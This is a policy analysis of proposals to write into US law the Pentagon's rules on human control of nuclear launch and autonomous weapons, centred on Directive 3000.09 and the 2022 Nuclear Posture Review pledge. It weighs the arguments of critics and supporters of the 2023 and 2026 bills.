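# Writing US Policies on Human Control of Weapons into Statute

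## The two policies and how a statute differs from them

In the United States, the rules that keep people in charge of weapons come mostly from the executive branch, not from Congress. The two most important documents are the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review (NPR) and Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The NPR, a public statement of nuclear policy, contains a pledge to keep a human in decisions about nuclear weapons. The directive, which the department issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, sets policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Since 2023, members of Congress have tried to codify both policies by writing them into an act of Congress. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) covers one recent attempt, in which a Senate committee voted for its own rules on autonomous weapons.

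What a law would change about the Pentagon's existing policies depends partly on its wording, because "human control" only loosely describes what either policy requires. It also depends on procedure, including who may alter the rule or set it aside and whether anyone outside the Pentagon has to agree.

### The nuclear pledge

The pledge is one sentence in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). The department promised that the United States would in all cases "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to "initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". The sentence ends a passage on accidental and unauthorized launch, in which the department also explained that it can fire missiles during an incoming attack but does not rely on doing so.

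A human is in the loop when an action cannot proceed until a person takes a positive step, such as turning a key. On a natural reading, the word "informing" extends the pledge to detecting and describing an attack before the president decides, and "executing" extends it to transmitting the order afterward. It is hard to say how far back the pledge reaches. The department did not define the critical actions, name an official to check them or describe a procedure for exceptions.

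*Five Things Everyone Should Know About the Nuclear Posture Review*, a guide from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, describes a posture review as a new president's chance to set out how nuclear policy should work, and as top-level guidance for later decisions. The Defense Department published an edition on October 27, 2022, in one volume with the National Defense Strategy and the Missile Defense Review, according to the Congressional Research Service's analysis, *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). The previous edition dated from 2018. A posture review is not an order or a regulation, and the instructions that military planners must follow are issued separately. The president approves guidance on the use of nuclear weapons, and the secretary of defense approves the plans that officers build from it.

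Posture reviews do not expire, and nobody has to revoke one. An administration that disagrees with its predecessor's review publishes a new one or lets the old one fall out of use. The second Trump administration has so far not published a new one. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* reports that Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, told the Senate Armed Services Committee on March 3, 2026 that there would be no formal posture review. Colby added that the declaratory policy of the first Trump term, meaning what the government then announced about nuclear use, was "very good". The department chose to conduct a less formal "nuclear strategy review" instead, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, published in August 2026. The pledge therefore survived into the summer of 2026 in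 a document that the second Trump administration had neither replaced nor reissued.

The American, British and French governments made a very similar commitment in a joint working paper for an August 2022 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records that they committed themselves to human "control and involvement" in the same critical actions. A working paper creates no treaty obligation, but a government that dropped the pledge at home would also have to explain itself to two allies.

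### What Directive 3000.09 requires

A directive is firmer than a posture review. It is an internal order, with numbered paragraphs and named officials, that binds the whole Department of Defense (which has also used the secondary name Department of War since September 2025). *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies to the armed services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the defense agencies, and covers a weapon from design through testing to use in the field. It does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines or munitions that an operator guides by hand.

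The definitions depend on whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that does not need an operator's permission to fire is autonomous even if an operator can watch it and stop it; the department calls such a weapon operator-supervised. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular flight of enemy aircraft is semi-autonomous, but a missile that searches for any tank of a given model is not, because a type of target does not count as a specific group.

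The department requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), human judgment here means involvement in the broader decision about how, when, where and why to employ a weapon, including a determination that its use will comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. It does not mean manual control of each engagement, and the primer corrects news reports, which often describe the standard as a requirement that a human control the weapon. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, quotes an example from Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the research service, in which a human assesses the operational environment and decides to deploy a weapon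 that can then operate autonomously. The Congressional Research Service also points out that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

The word "appropriate" gives the department further discretion. In a 2018 white paper, the US government called it a flexible term and explained that no single level of judgment suits every weapon, every kind of warfare or even every function within one weapon. This is reasonable, since a ship's crew under missile attack may have seconds to decide, while planners may spend days on a strike against a bridge. But a law that merely repeated the phrase would leave the same officials with the same flexibility.

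The department does attach more concrete requirements to the standard. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or get more input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch functions on and off. Testers must try the hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts, and test them again after later changes.

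The directive also requires a senior review of autonomous weapon systems unless an exemption applies. This review is its main procedural requirement. It also covers older weapons that an armed service converts to autonomous operation, and new versions of approved weapons if their algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the reviewers approved.

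Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking officer in the US military. For a major program, formal development starts at the Milestone B acquisition decision. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, for which the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Fielding means operational use and excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so a prototype can go through all three before the second approval.

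At the development stage, the officials verify that the design allows for appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that test plans exist, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they verify that demonstrations have shown commanders and operators can exercise judgment with the system as built, and that tests have shown engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. The department must also have completed a legal review and set up monitoring to catch changes in the weapon's surroundings or data that could make it fail. If the officials withhold approval, the department may not develop or field the system.

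Four groups of weapons skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised systems that defend bases with personnel, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against sudden or massed attack;
- operator-supervised systems that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
- autonomous systems that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force.

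The last three exemptions cover only weapons that target materiel, such as incoming missiles, not people. All four groups still go through the department's ordinary approvals, and officials are supposed to document why the exemption applies.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the senior review may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive it. The waiver clause is a single sentence that does not define urgency or set a time limit. The requirement that a weapon allow appropriate human judgment is in a separate paragraph, which the clause does not mention. That requirement therefore still applies to a weapon that skips the review, although three senior officials will not have verified that the weapon meets it.

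Congress has already legislated on the directive through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law, mostly by imposing reporting requirements. Under the act for fiscal year 2024, the secretary of defense must notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons. The 2025 act requires yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Under the 2026 act, the department must also give notice of each waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified document that describes the weapon, the rationale and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that this requirement does not make the department update the committees if it extends a waiver beyond the expected period. None of these provisions stops the department from granting a waiver or changing the standard.

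### Who can change each instrument

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks alone approved the 2023 directive, and her approval also cancelled the 2012 edition, which an earlier deputy secretary, Ashton Carter, had issued. Minor changes do not require a new edition. In May 2017 the Department of Defense amended *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) to update organizational titles and references, without changing the policy. In practice, officials have revised the policy more slowly than the procedure allows. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original, describes the 2023 text in an annotated edition as the first major update since 2012.

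The department also interprets its own directive. The under secretary for policy issues guidance on how to apply it, and a working group of officials from across the department advises the armed services on whether a weapon needs senior review. The deputy secretary can waive that review and can also rewrite the directive so that no waiver is needed.

A president can override all of this with a memorandum, a signed instruction to the agencies. President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, of June 5, 2026, revoked certain of the Biden administration's restrictions, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* notes. It also ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 by early September, which NOTUS's news report *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* places at the center of the argument over military AI.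 A memorandum prevails over a directive because the secretary of defense answers to the president, but it does not bind the next president in the same way.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Who interprets it | Who can waive it | What it takes to end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posture review | The Defense Department, for the president | The administration in office | No set procedure; the president can depart from it | A new review, or neglect |
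| Directive 3000.09 | The secretary or deputy secretary of defense | The department, chiefly the under secretary for policy | The deputy secretary, for the senior review only | One signature in the department, with notice to Congress |
| Presidential memorandum | The president | The president and the agencies concerned | The president | One signature by the same or a later president |
| Statute | Both chambers of Congress with the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber over a veto | Agencies first; courts if a case reaches them | Only an official whom Congress empowers | Another statute, or an expiry date in the text |

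The bottom row shows the simplest case for codification. To remove a statutory rule, an administration would need to win votes in Congress and ask for them publicly. However, agencies are still the first to interpret any statute, and a generous interpretation of a vague term can last for years if nobody is in a position to sue.

Congress can also draft a statute in ways that remove much of its difference from the directive. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that, if Congress codifies all or part of the directive, it might preserve the department's ability to waive or deviate from some of the policy, so that the rule is not too rigid. For the more prescriptive versions, they propose a sunset clause that would end the law after a year or two unless Congress renewed it. These are reasonable precautions for a technology that changes this fast. But a statute with a broad waiver and a two-year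 limit would differ little from the directive it codified, and it could well expire sooner than the directive would be replaced, since the 2012 text lasted a decade.

### Four forms a statute can take

"Putting it into law" can mean several things, and they differ a good deal in strength.

A prohibition forbids an act outright. Congress used one in the fiscal year 2019 NDAA, which in effect barred the government from using equipment from Huawei, ZTE and certain other Chinese telecommunications companies. It used another in the 2026 act, against foreign AI products such as DeepSeek. A weapons prohibition would forbid anyone to field or fire a weapon without a stated kind of human involvement.

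A funding ban forbids officials to spend federal money on a particular act. Senator Edward Markey and three colleagues proposed one in May 2023 in the U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023), which did not become law. The bill would have barred the use of federal funds for an autonomous weapon system outside "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for such a launch. It defined meaningful human control, a stricter standard than the directive's human judgment, as human control of the selection and engagement of targets, and of the time, location and manner of use.

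The senators applied that bill's ban to money for any fiscal year, whereas a funding limit in an annual act often covers one year and then lapses. They also took their definition of an autonomous weapon system from Directive 3000.09 "as in effect on the date of the enactment". Without those words, the department might have been able to narrow the ban later by rewriting the directive's glossary. Anyone who codifies the directive by reference must choose between fixing the definition, which can then go out of date as weapons change, and letting it follow later revisions, which leaves the scope of the law to the officials it is meant to bind.

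Congress can also require the department to keep or write a policy, and choose how much of the substance to leave to it. The House committee's draft of the fiscal year 2027 NDAA does this. It would give the department one year to update its autonomous weapons policy, and would require the policy to include provisions that preserve human command responsibility for the use of force. The Senate committee's draft is far more detailed and sets a more defined minimum standard, so the duty it imposes is closer to a rule.

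When a statute only imposes a duty, its effect depends on who follows up. In the 2026 act, Congress ordered the department to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, whose tasks include developing a strategy with guardrails to maintain appropriate human decision-making. The act gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and required little more than a meeting every three months and a report by January 31, 2027. The department had to set up the committee by April 1, 2026. Three months later, Basumallik and colleagues could find no public material showing whether it had met that deadline, and the law did not require the department to disclose this.

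Finally, Congress can enact a statement of policy, which declares what US policy is but usually imposes no duties or penalties, so a court would be unlikely to enforce it against an official who departs from it. A "sense of Congress" is weaker still because it records only an opinion. Markey's bill included one alongside the funding ban, saying that artificial intelligence should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. That was arguably the broadest sentence in the bill, but it had no legal force. The ban itself covered only the use of autonomous weapon systems as the directive defined them.

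### From committee draft to law

The NDAA is the usual vehicle for provisions of this kind because it is one of the few bills that Congress regards as having to pass every year. Members attach measures to it that would struggle to get a vote on their own. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees each write a draft in sessions known as markups, and each chamber then debates, amends and votes on its own version. Negotiators settle the differences in a formal conference committee or in informal talks between the committees' leaders. Both chambers must pass the agreed text before it goes to the president. Congress can override a veto, as it did on January 1, 2021, after President Trump vetoed the fiscal year 2021 act.

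The NDAA sets policy and authorizes spending, but the money generally comes from separate appropriations acts. A funding ban in one law can therefore miss money provided under another. Markey and the other sponsors closed that gap by covering funds "authorized to be appropriated or otherwise made available".

Lawmakers can drop a provision at any stage, and the final negotiation is the hardest for outsiders to follow. Shortly before the 2026 act passed, negotiators removed a proposal to have federal law override state AI laws. In July 2026 Basumallik and colleagues warned that the final text on autonomous weapons, if there was one, might differ substantially from both committee drafts for 2027. They also noted that the Senate draft repeats the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in several places but does not directly address the deputy secretary's waiver, so it is unclear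 whether the waiver would survive enactment.

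## The case that codification adds nothing or does harm

Critics of codification object for different reasons, and some would reject each other's. Defense officials maintain that US forces already follow the rule Congress wants to enact. Some people who want tighter limits on military AI dismiss the bills as symbolic. The White House and several retired officers worry instead that a law would change military practice for the worse. A fact that supports one of these arguments often weakens another, so it matters who is making each argument.

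### The claim that the rule already exists

A Defense Department official told NOTUS in the summer of 2026 that the military complies with its established policies and keeps a human "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that, under Directive 3000.09, an operator has always been in the loop when forces use autonomous capabilities. On this view, a statute would be redundant because it would forbid something that nobody does. Vice President JD Vance has also endorsed the principle, telling Air Force Academy graduates in May 2026 that humans, not machines, must make decisions over life and death.

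Presidents and commanders have their own reasons to keep control of weapons, which gives the argument some support. It is hard to see why a president would let software decide whether to use nuclear weapons, the gravest power of the office. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do may lose troops to it. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, told NOTUS that the planned rewrite was not a great concern because the military could be trusted to prioritize the reliability of the weapons it deploys.

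However, the official's account of the directive is wrong. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* states that the directive's standard of human judgment does not mean a human in the loop. A bill that required an operator to approve each lethal engagement would therefore forbid engagements that current policy allows. The redundancy argument is stronger for nuclear weapons, because the 2022 pledge does promise a human in the loop.

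Self-interest is also a limited safeguard of human control. A president who wants to keep control of nuclear weapons might still want a machine to carry out orders given in advance, in case an attack destroys the chain of command first. A ship's captain facing a swarm of drones may care more about speed than about approving each shot. Both would still, in a sense, be making the decision, but earlier and in more general terms.

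The argument also depends on the policy staying as it is. In the June 2026 memorandum that ordered the rewrite, President Trump also told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly's amendment to codify the directive would effectively override that order. This may overstate the conflict, because the president did not tell the Pentagon to take humans out of decisions to use force. But a provision that could limit the rewrite is not redundant, even if it repeats the 2023 text.

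### The claim that the law would be symbolic

Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University who has written a book on automation in warfare, expects little from the 2026 bills. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would bar lethal uses of autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", but it does not clearly define "appropriate". In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, González thinks this loophole will probably make the bill meaningless.

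González has a different complaint about a bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, which would require senior defense officials to approve "high-consequence" uses of AI such as support for lethal targeting. Those officials would include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a committed advocate of military AI. González asks why Congress would pass a law to regulate the technology and then let Michael approve its use.

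A symbolic law would let members of Congress tell voters that they had kept humans in charge while contractors went on building the same weapons. The history of the Senate provisions is at least consistent with this. Slotkin expected the AI Guardrails Act to go into the base text of the defense bill, the draft that both parties accept before members offer amendments, and took this as a sign that it was not controversial. The parties can agree more easily on a phrase that each can interpret differently. Basumallik and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the AI steering committee that Congress created in the 2026 act, since such committees sometimes do more to signal concern than to prompt serious work.

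The Senate committee's draft repeats the directive's phrase but, according to the Arms Control Association, would also require ways for operators to intervene in or terminate an engagement, records of how a system selected its targets, and a repository of failures and near misses. Engineers would have to build some of these features, and officials would have to keep the records, even if no one settled what "appropriate" means. The charge of symbolism is therefore fair for the main standard but much less so for the technical requirements.

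González also does not defend the status quo. The natural way to fix a vague standard is to make it precise, but critics on the other side fear precision most. A senator who tightened the definition to satisfy González would give the Pentagon a stronger reason to object.

### The case against the 2023 nuclear launch bill

Curtis McGiffin and Adam Lowther argue in detail that Senator Markey's proposed funding ban would do harm, in 19FortyFive's *The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act is Bad Legislation*. McGiffin is a retired Air Force colonel who spent almost three decades as a nuclear operator, and Lowther worked on nuclear issues as an Air Force civil servant. Both are vice presidents of the National Institute for Deterrence Studies. They accept that the ban would codify existing policy, and they think its purpose is to prevent the next president from changing that policy.

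McGiffin and Lowther begin with deterrence. They argue that a threat to retaliate works only if an adversary believes it, and that uncertainty about the response puts the risk on whoever strikes first. They therefore want Washington to stop telling Russia and China what it will not do. Their example is Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union developed in the early 1980s. They say that once activated, it automatically launches intercontinental missiles if the missile forces lose contact with the leadership. They credit it with causing US planners to shift their focus away from leadership targets.

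McGiffin and Lowther also argue that planners can no longer assume they have 30 minutes before Russian land-based missiles arrive, or 15 minutes before submarine-launched missiles do, and that hypersonic glide vehicles leave even less time for detection. Machine learning could help the president understand an attack and get an order through before the missiles land. Each algorithm would have a specific function within nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), a network of more than 100 systems for detecting an attack and transmitting orders, and would not control the whole network. They fear that the bill would block such tools even where they made the president's decision faster and better informed.

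McGiffin and Lowther also suggest a more radical change. At present the United States would detect an attack, decide on a response and then direct its forces. They think it may need to decide first, with the president choosing responses to particular situations before any crisis and an NC3 system with machine learning then acting on those choices. They compare this to an advance medical directive, which tells doctors what a patient wants if the patient is incapacitated.

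Finally, they argue that Russia and China would not follow an American example. They write that both countries are rapidly integrating AI into command and control, and would have less reason to negotiate over a capability that Congress had already ruled out.

The complaint about NC3 tools does not match the bill's text very well. The ban covered only autonomous weapon systems that launch nuclear weapons or choose their targets. Software that sorts satellite data or speeds up a message is not a weapon system, so the ban probably would not cover it. McGiffin and Lowther nonetheless describe the bill as a ban on any artificial intelligence in the NC3 decision system. It is more plausible that cautious officials might shelve a useful program because they could not tell advising on targets from selecting them, but McGiffin and Lowther do not name a program that this would affect.

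The pre-planned launch is a better example, because a machine that detected an attack and fired on standing orders would almost certainly fall under the ban. But it would also break the 2022 pledge. The pledge has already reduced strategic ambiguity too, because the Defense Department published it, so Moscow and Beijing know what the United States has said it will not do. McGiffin and Lowther are therefore objecting to the policy itself, and the extra harm from a statute is that a later president would find the policy harder to drop.

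The medical comparison also leaves out the doctor, who examines the patient before applying the directive and can notice an error in the diagnosis. In a fully automatic system, software would decide whether the president's conditions had been met, and nobody could stop a launch caused by a false alarm. If officers still made that decision, the plan might well comply with the bill, which does not prevent a president from choosing responses in advance.

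### Objections to the 2026 provisions

The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026), dated July 21, sets out the White House's main objection. It opposes section 1524 of the House defense bill, which contains the duty to update the autonomous weapons policy. The budget office objects to imprecise language and to mandatory metrics for qualities it considers difficult to define and measure, such as the degree of "human involvement". It also objects to metrics and other constraints for AI decision-support systems, which advise people but do not fire weapons. It argues that the result would be an "overly bureaucratic approach" that would discourage innovation and slow the fielding of capabilities that will save American lives.

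These are mostly objections to new requirements. The directive covers weapons, not planning software, and does not impose a numerical measure of human involvement. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls the extension to planning tools a "big change" and says the military used many such tools to plan strikes in the war with Iran. A traditional planning group has built-in checks because its members have different expertise, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its recommendation. This explains why Congress might want rules for planning tools, and also why useful metrics would be hard to write.

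The administration's opposition is also fairly restrained. It "opposes" section 1524 but "strongly opposes" the bill's limits on building Navy ships abroad, and Defense Daily's *White House Details ‘Concerns’ With Shipbuilding, Spaced-Based Interceptor Oversight In House’s NDAA* focuses on those larger disputes. But section 1524 is the milder of the two proposals before Congress, so if the White House finds the House text too prescriptive, it will presumably like the more detailed Senate text even less.

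Republicans in Congress are divided. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that anyone who writes a policy on military AI will find it outdated six months later, and that the discussion has to include what adversaries are doing. He was talking about policy in general, but his point applies even more to a statute, which takes longer to amend. Senator Joni Ernst worries more that the rules are too thin. At a hearing on the Pentagon's budget request, which includes a massive increase for autonomous weapons, she said policy needed to scale with the spending and "probably" lagged behind, according to Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue*. The Republican majority on the Senate committee accepted the autonomous weapons text into its draft.

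Another bill, the Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act, which three House members introduced on July 17, would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal force. In Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), Eric Wesley, a retired Army lieutenant general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defense technology company, warn that this requirement could lead to American and civilian deaths if officials turned it into a rigid demand for real-time approval.

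One argument against codification uses the example of a commander who authorizes a system to attack enemy armored vehicles for one hour within a defined area. The commander sets the rules of engagement, the level of confidence the system must reach and the conditions for aborting. On this view, a person has already decided where, when and against whom to use force. Requiring another approval in the last second before a strike might add little if the operator has been awake for 18 hours, is under fire and has no time to check what the system has found.

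Wesley and Poynton also cite John Murray, a retired general who led Army Futures Command, who recalled that a tank gunner could qualify for battle by correctly identifying 80 percent of vehicles on flash cards, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8 percent on recognition tasks. But they do not show that the gunner and the algorithms took the same test, and a recognition score does not measure how either would cope with an enemy who disguises vehicles. Wesley and Poynton themselves recall that Patriot missile batteries fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three crew members, after failures that involved software, displays and operators' trust in the system.

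Wesley and Poynton do not oppose codification as such. They acknowledge that the bill's wording leaves room for judgment at different points in the chain of command. They want Congress to define command responsibility throughout that chain and to require stricter review for weapons that select human targets. They would also keep autonomous nuclear launch "absolutely prohibited", a position on which they disagree with McGiffin and Lowther. But they too worry about rivals who accept no such limits, and write that "unilateral restraint is not arms control".

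### How a redundant law could do harm

A law identical to current policy cannot both change nothing and slow the military down. If the scope, the waiver and the officials who interpret the rule all stay the same, the Pentagon may field the same weapons immediately after the law takes effect as it could before. Anyone who predicts harm therefore has to explain what would cause it. The law might go beyond the policy, it might match the policy now but prevent useful changes later, or officials might interpret a statute more cautiously than an internal order with the same words because they cannot ask a superior in the department to revise it.

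| Critic | Text at issue | Source of the harm | Would an exact copy of current policy do the same harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGiffin and Lowther in 19FortyFive | 2023 nuclear launch bill | Loss of a future option to automate launch; caution about NC3 tools | Partly, since it would make the pledge harder to drop |
| Office of Management and Budget | Section 1524 of the House bill | Required metrics and rules for decision-support systems | Mostly not |
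| Wesley and Poynton in Small Wars Journal | Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act | A rigid reading that demands approval of each engagement | No, unless officials misread the directive in the same way |
| Rounds in NOTUS | Policy on military AI in general | Technology that changes faster than the text | Yes |

Someone can consistently believe that a law would be redundant today and harmful in five years, but they should have some idea of what the Pentagon might need to change. McGiffin and Lowther do, since they want to keep the option of launching on pre-planned orders. The Pentagon official who assured NOTUS that a human is always in the loop did not suggest any circumstances in which that should stop.

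Opponents also object that a statute would bind only the United States, but this is already true of Directive 3000.09 and the nuclear pledge. A statute would make these policies harder to abandon if a rival gained an advantage. Supporters of codification value that constraint and opponents fear it, partly because they disagree about whether future officials are more likely to relax the rules for good reasons or bad ones.

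### Ways to keep a statute flexible

Congress could make a statutory rule less rigid by allowing waivers. Slotkin's bill would let the secretary of defense exempt an autonomous weapon from the bill's limits in "extraordinary circumstances" affecting national security. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association considers the exceptions in the Slotkin and Gillibrand bills very strict, because senior officials would have to give a credible explanation. But he concedes that a determined Pentagon will always find a way around Congress.

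A waiver works better for an emergency than for an obsolete definition. If engineers developed a safer design that did not fit the statutory terms, the department would have to keep waiving the law for ordinary purchases. Notice to Congress makes such repeated waivers easier to detect, though the existing reports have gaps. Basumallik and colleagues warn that a waiver from an earlier year might not appear in the department's annual report, and recommend regular updates on any waiver with no end date.

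Gillibrand's bill is stricter about fully autonomous weapons. The secretary would have to ask Congress to pass a joint resolution before the military used or fielded one. John Ramming Chappell, an adviser at the Center for Civilians in Conflict, prefers this kind of affirmative vote to waivers constrained only by a president's own determination and some reporting duties. But requiring a vote means an unrelated dispute could hold up an urgent request. In July 2026, Senate Democrats blocked the annual defense bill over the war with Iran, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reports.

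Sunset clauses deal with the problem of outdated text more directly. Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former Air Force chief information officer, thinks AI targeting tools call for legislative oversight "at a minimum", but worries that Congress will be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improves. A sunset would address that worry. The one- or two-year limit that Basumallik and colleagues suggest would also give the Pentagon a regular opportunity to report operational problems, and the annual defense bill would be a convenient place to fix them.

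Not all of the rule needs to expire, however. The sponsors of the Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act put a five-year limit on the technical duty to verify targets against a second source that AI did not generate alone, but not on the requirement for human command responsibility. They also exempted missile defense, where an operator may not have time to approve each shot, as Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) notes. Limiting only the technical duty seems better than setting a single expiry date, because the principle that a commander answers for the use of force will probably go out of date more slowly than a rule about data sources.

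Congress can also require the department to maintain a policy and leave the details to officials. This would suit Michael, who, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, is developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. Congress did something similar for AI models in the 2026 act, which required the Pentagon to write an assessment framework but set no performance thresholds. Basumallik and colleagues find this understandable, since statutory standards can quickly become outdated and are hard to change, but they think Congress could have given more guidance on terms such as "governance structures".

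Section 1524 imposes a duty of this kind, and the White House still opposes it. Most of the stated objections would disappear if Congress removed the metrics and the provisions on decision support. But the department would then have wide discretion at a time when its leaders want to move quickly. In a January 2026 memorandum, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". If the statute required only that the department maintain a policy, an official with those priorities could comply by adopting a very permissive one.

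Slotkin argued in an interview with ChinaTalk that no single defense secretary or company should decide how the military uses AI in matters of life and death, because a newcomer could make the rules "too onerous or too lax". A statutory minimum would limit how far a secretary could weaken the rules, but it wouldn't stop a cautious secretary from adding reviews and approvals that slowed the military far more than the statute did.

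## The case that codification adds something

The members of Congress who first proposed a law on human control of nuclear launches did not object to the Pentagon's policy. Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck announced their bill in April 2023, six months after the Defense Department published that policy. Their press release, which Framingham Source reprinted, described the bill as a safeguard against "any future change in policy". Lieu wanted a person to control nuclear weapons "no matter what happens in the future".

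By 2026 the supporters were a larger group with more varied aims. Between March and June, Democratic Senators Elissa Slotkin, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Kelly, Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced bills on military AI. On October 22, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, published *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, in which Allison McManus called for "robust guardrails" in the annual defense bill. By then the House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate's was still a committee draft, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

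These people give several reasons for a law, and it is possible to accept one and reject the rest.

### Durability

Codification would keep any one person from undoing the policy, as a new secretary of defense can now do by rewriting the directive. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and two other advocacy groups made this point in a June 3 letter to the Armed Services Committees, writing that officials can rewrite the directive at any time "with no vote in Congress" (ARI 2026). Two days later, President Trump ordered the directive rewritten.

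Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Tbilisi, gave a fuller version of the argument to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer in Small Wars Journal. Tsotniashvili said that executive branch directives can be "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" without congressional approval. Of these three, a statute best prevents revision. It prevents waivers only if Congress withholds or limits the power to grant them, and it prevents reinterpretation only as far as Congress defines the statute's terms.

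Slotkin's bill shows how Congress could deal with the department revising its directive. Besides limiting lethal force, the text from the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin (2026) would require all other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with the directive "dated January 25, 2023". The department could issue a new directive, but the law would still refer to the old one. However, this would presumably preserve all of the old text, including the sentence that lets the deputy secretary waive the senior review.

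Coons and Reed would instead write their rules into Title 10 of the US Code, the permanent body of law on the armed forces. They would also require annual reports to Congress through 2037, a period that includes three more presidential elections.

### Public votes on lethal force

Some supporters care more about who makes the rules than about how long they last. They think elected representatives should vote in public on when a machine may kill. Senator Elissa Slotkin said "Congress is behind" in her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026). Beyer, who co-sponsored a House bill with Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs in July 2026, said in Representative Barrett's office's *Barrett, Beyer, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Require Human Oversight* (2026) that Congress has a responsibility to set guardrails.

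A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic made this argument more pressing. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions. It designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. According to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), the dispute prompted Coons and Reed to write their bill.

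Someone could side with either party in that dispute and still object to settling the question in a contract negotiation. ARI and the other groups argued that without a law, the rules would be left to "defense contractors, technology companies, and executive branch officials".

This argument is about procedure, so it supports a permissive law as much as a strict one. The defense bill is also a poor guide to members' views on autonomous weapons. Kelly got his provision into the Senate draft and then voted against the whole bill in committee because of its $1.15 trillion price and the war with Iran, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report. Barrett proposed an amendment to stop AI from independently carrying out offensive lethal force, but it never reached the House floor. Even so, the bills gave outsiders a text to read and people to lobby, and officials can revise a directive without providing either.

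Other governments can also see a public vote, and some supporters expect them to take a law more seriously than a policy that one official can change. The sponsors of the 2023 bill cited a federal commission that had urged the US to affirm publicly that only humans can authorize nuclear use. In *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), Reed wanted safeguards that would provide "a framework for other nations".

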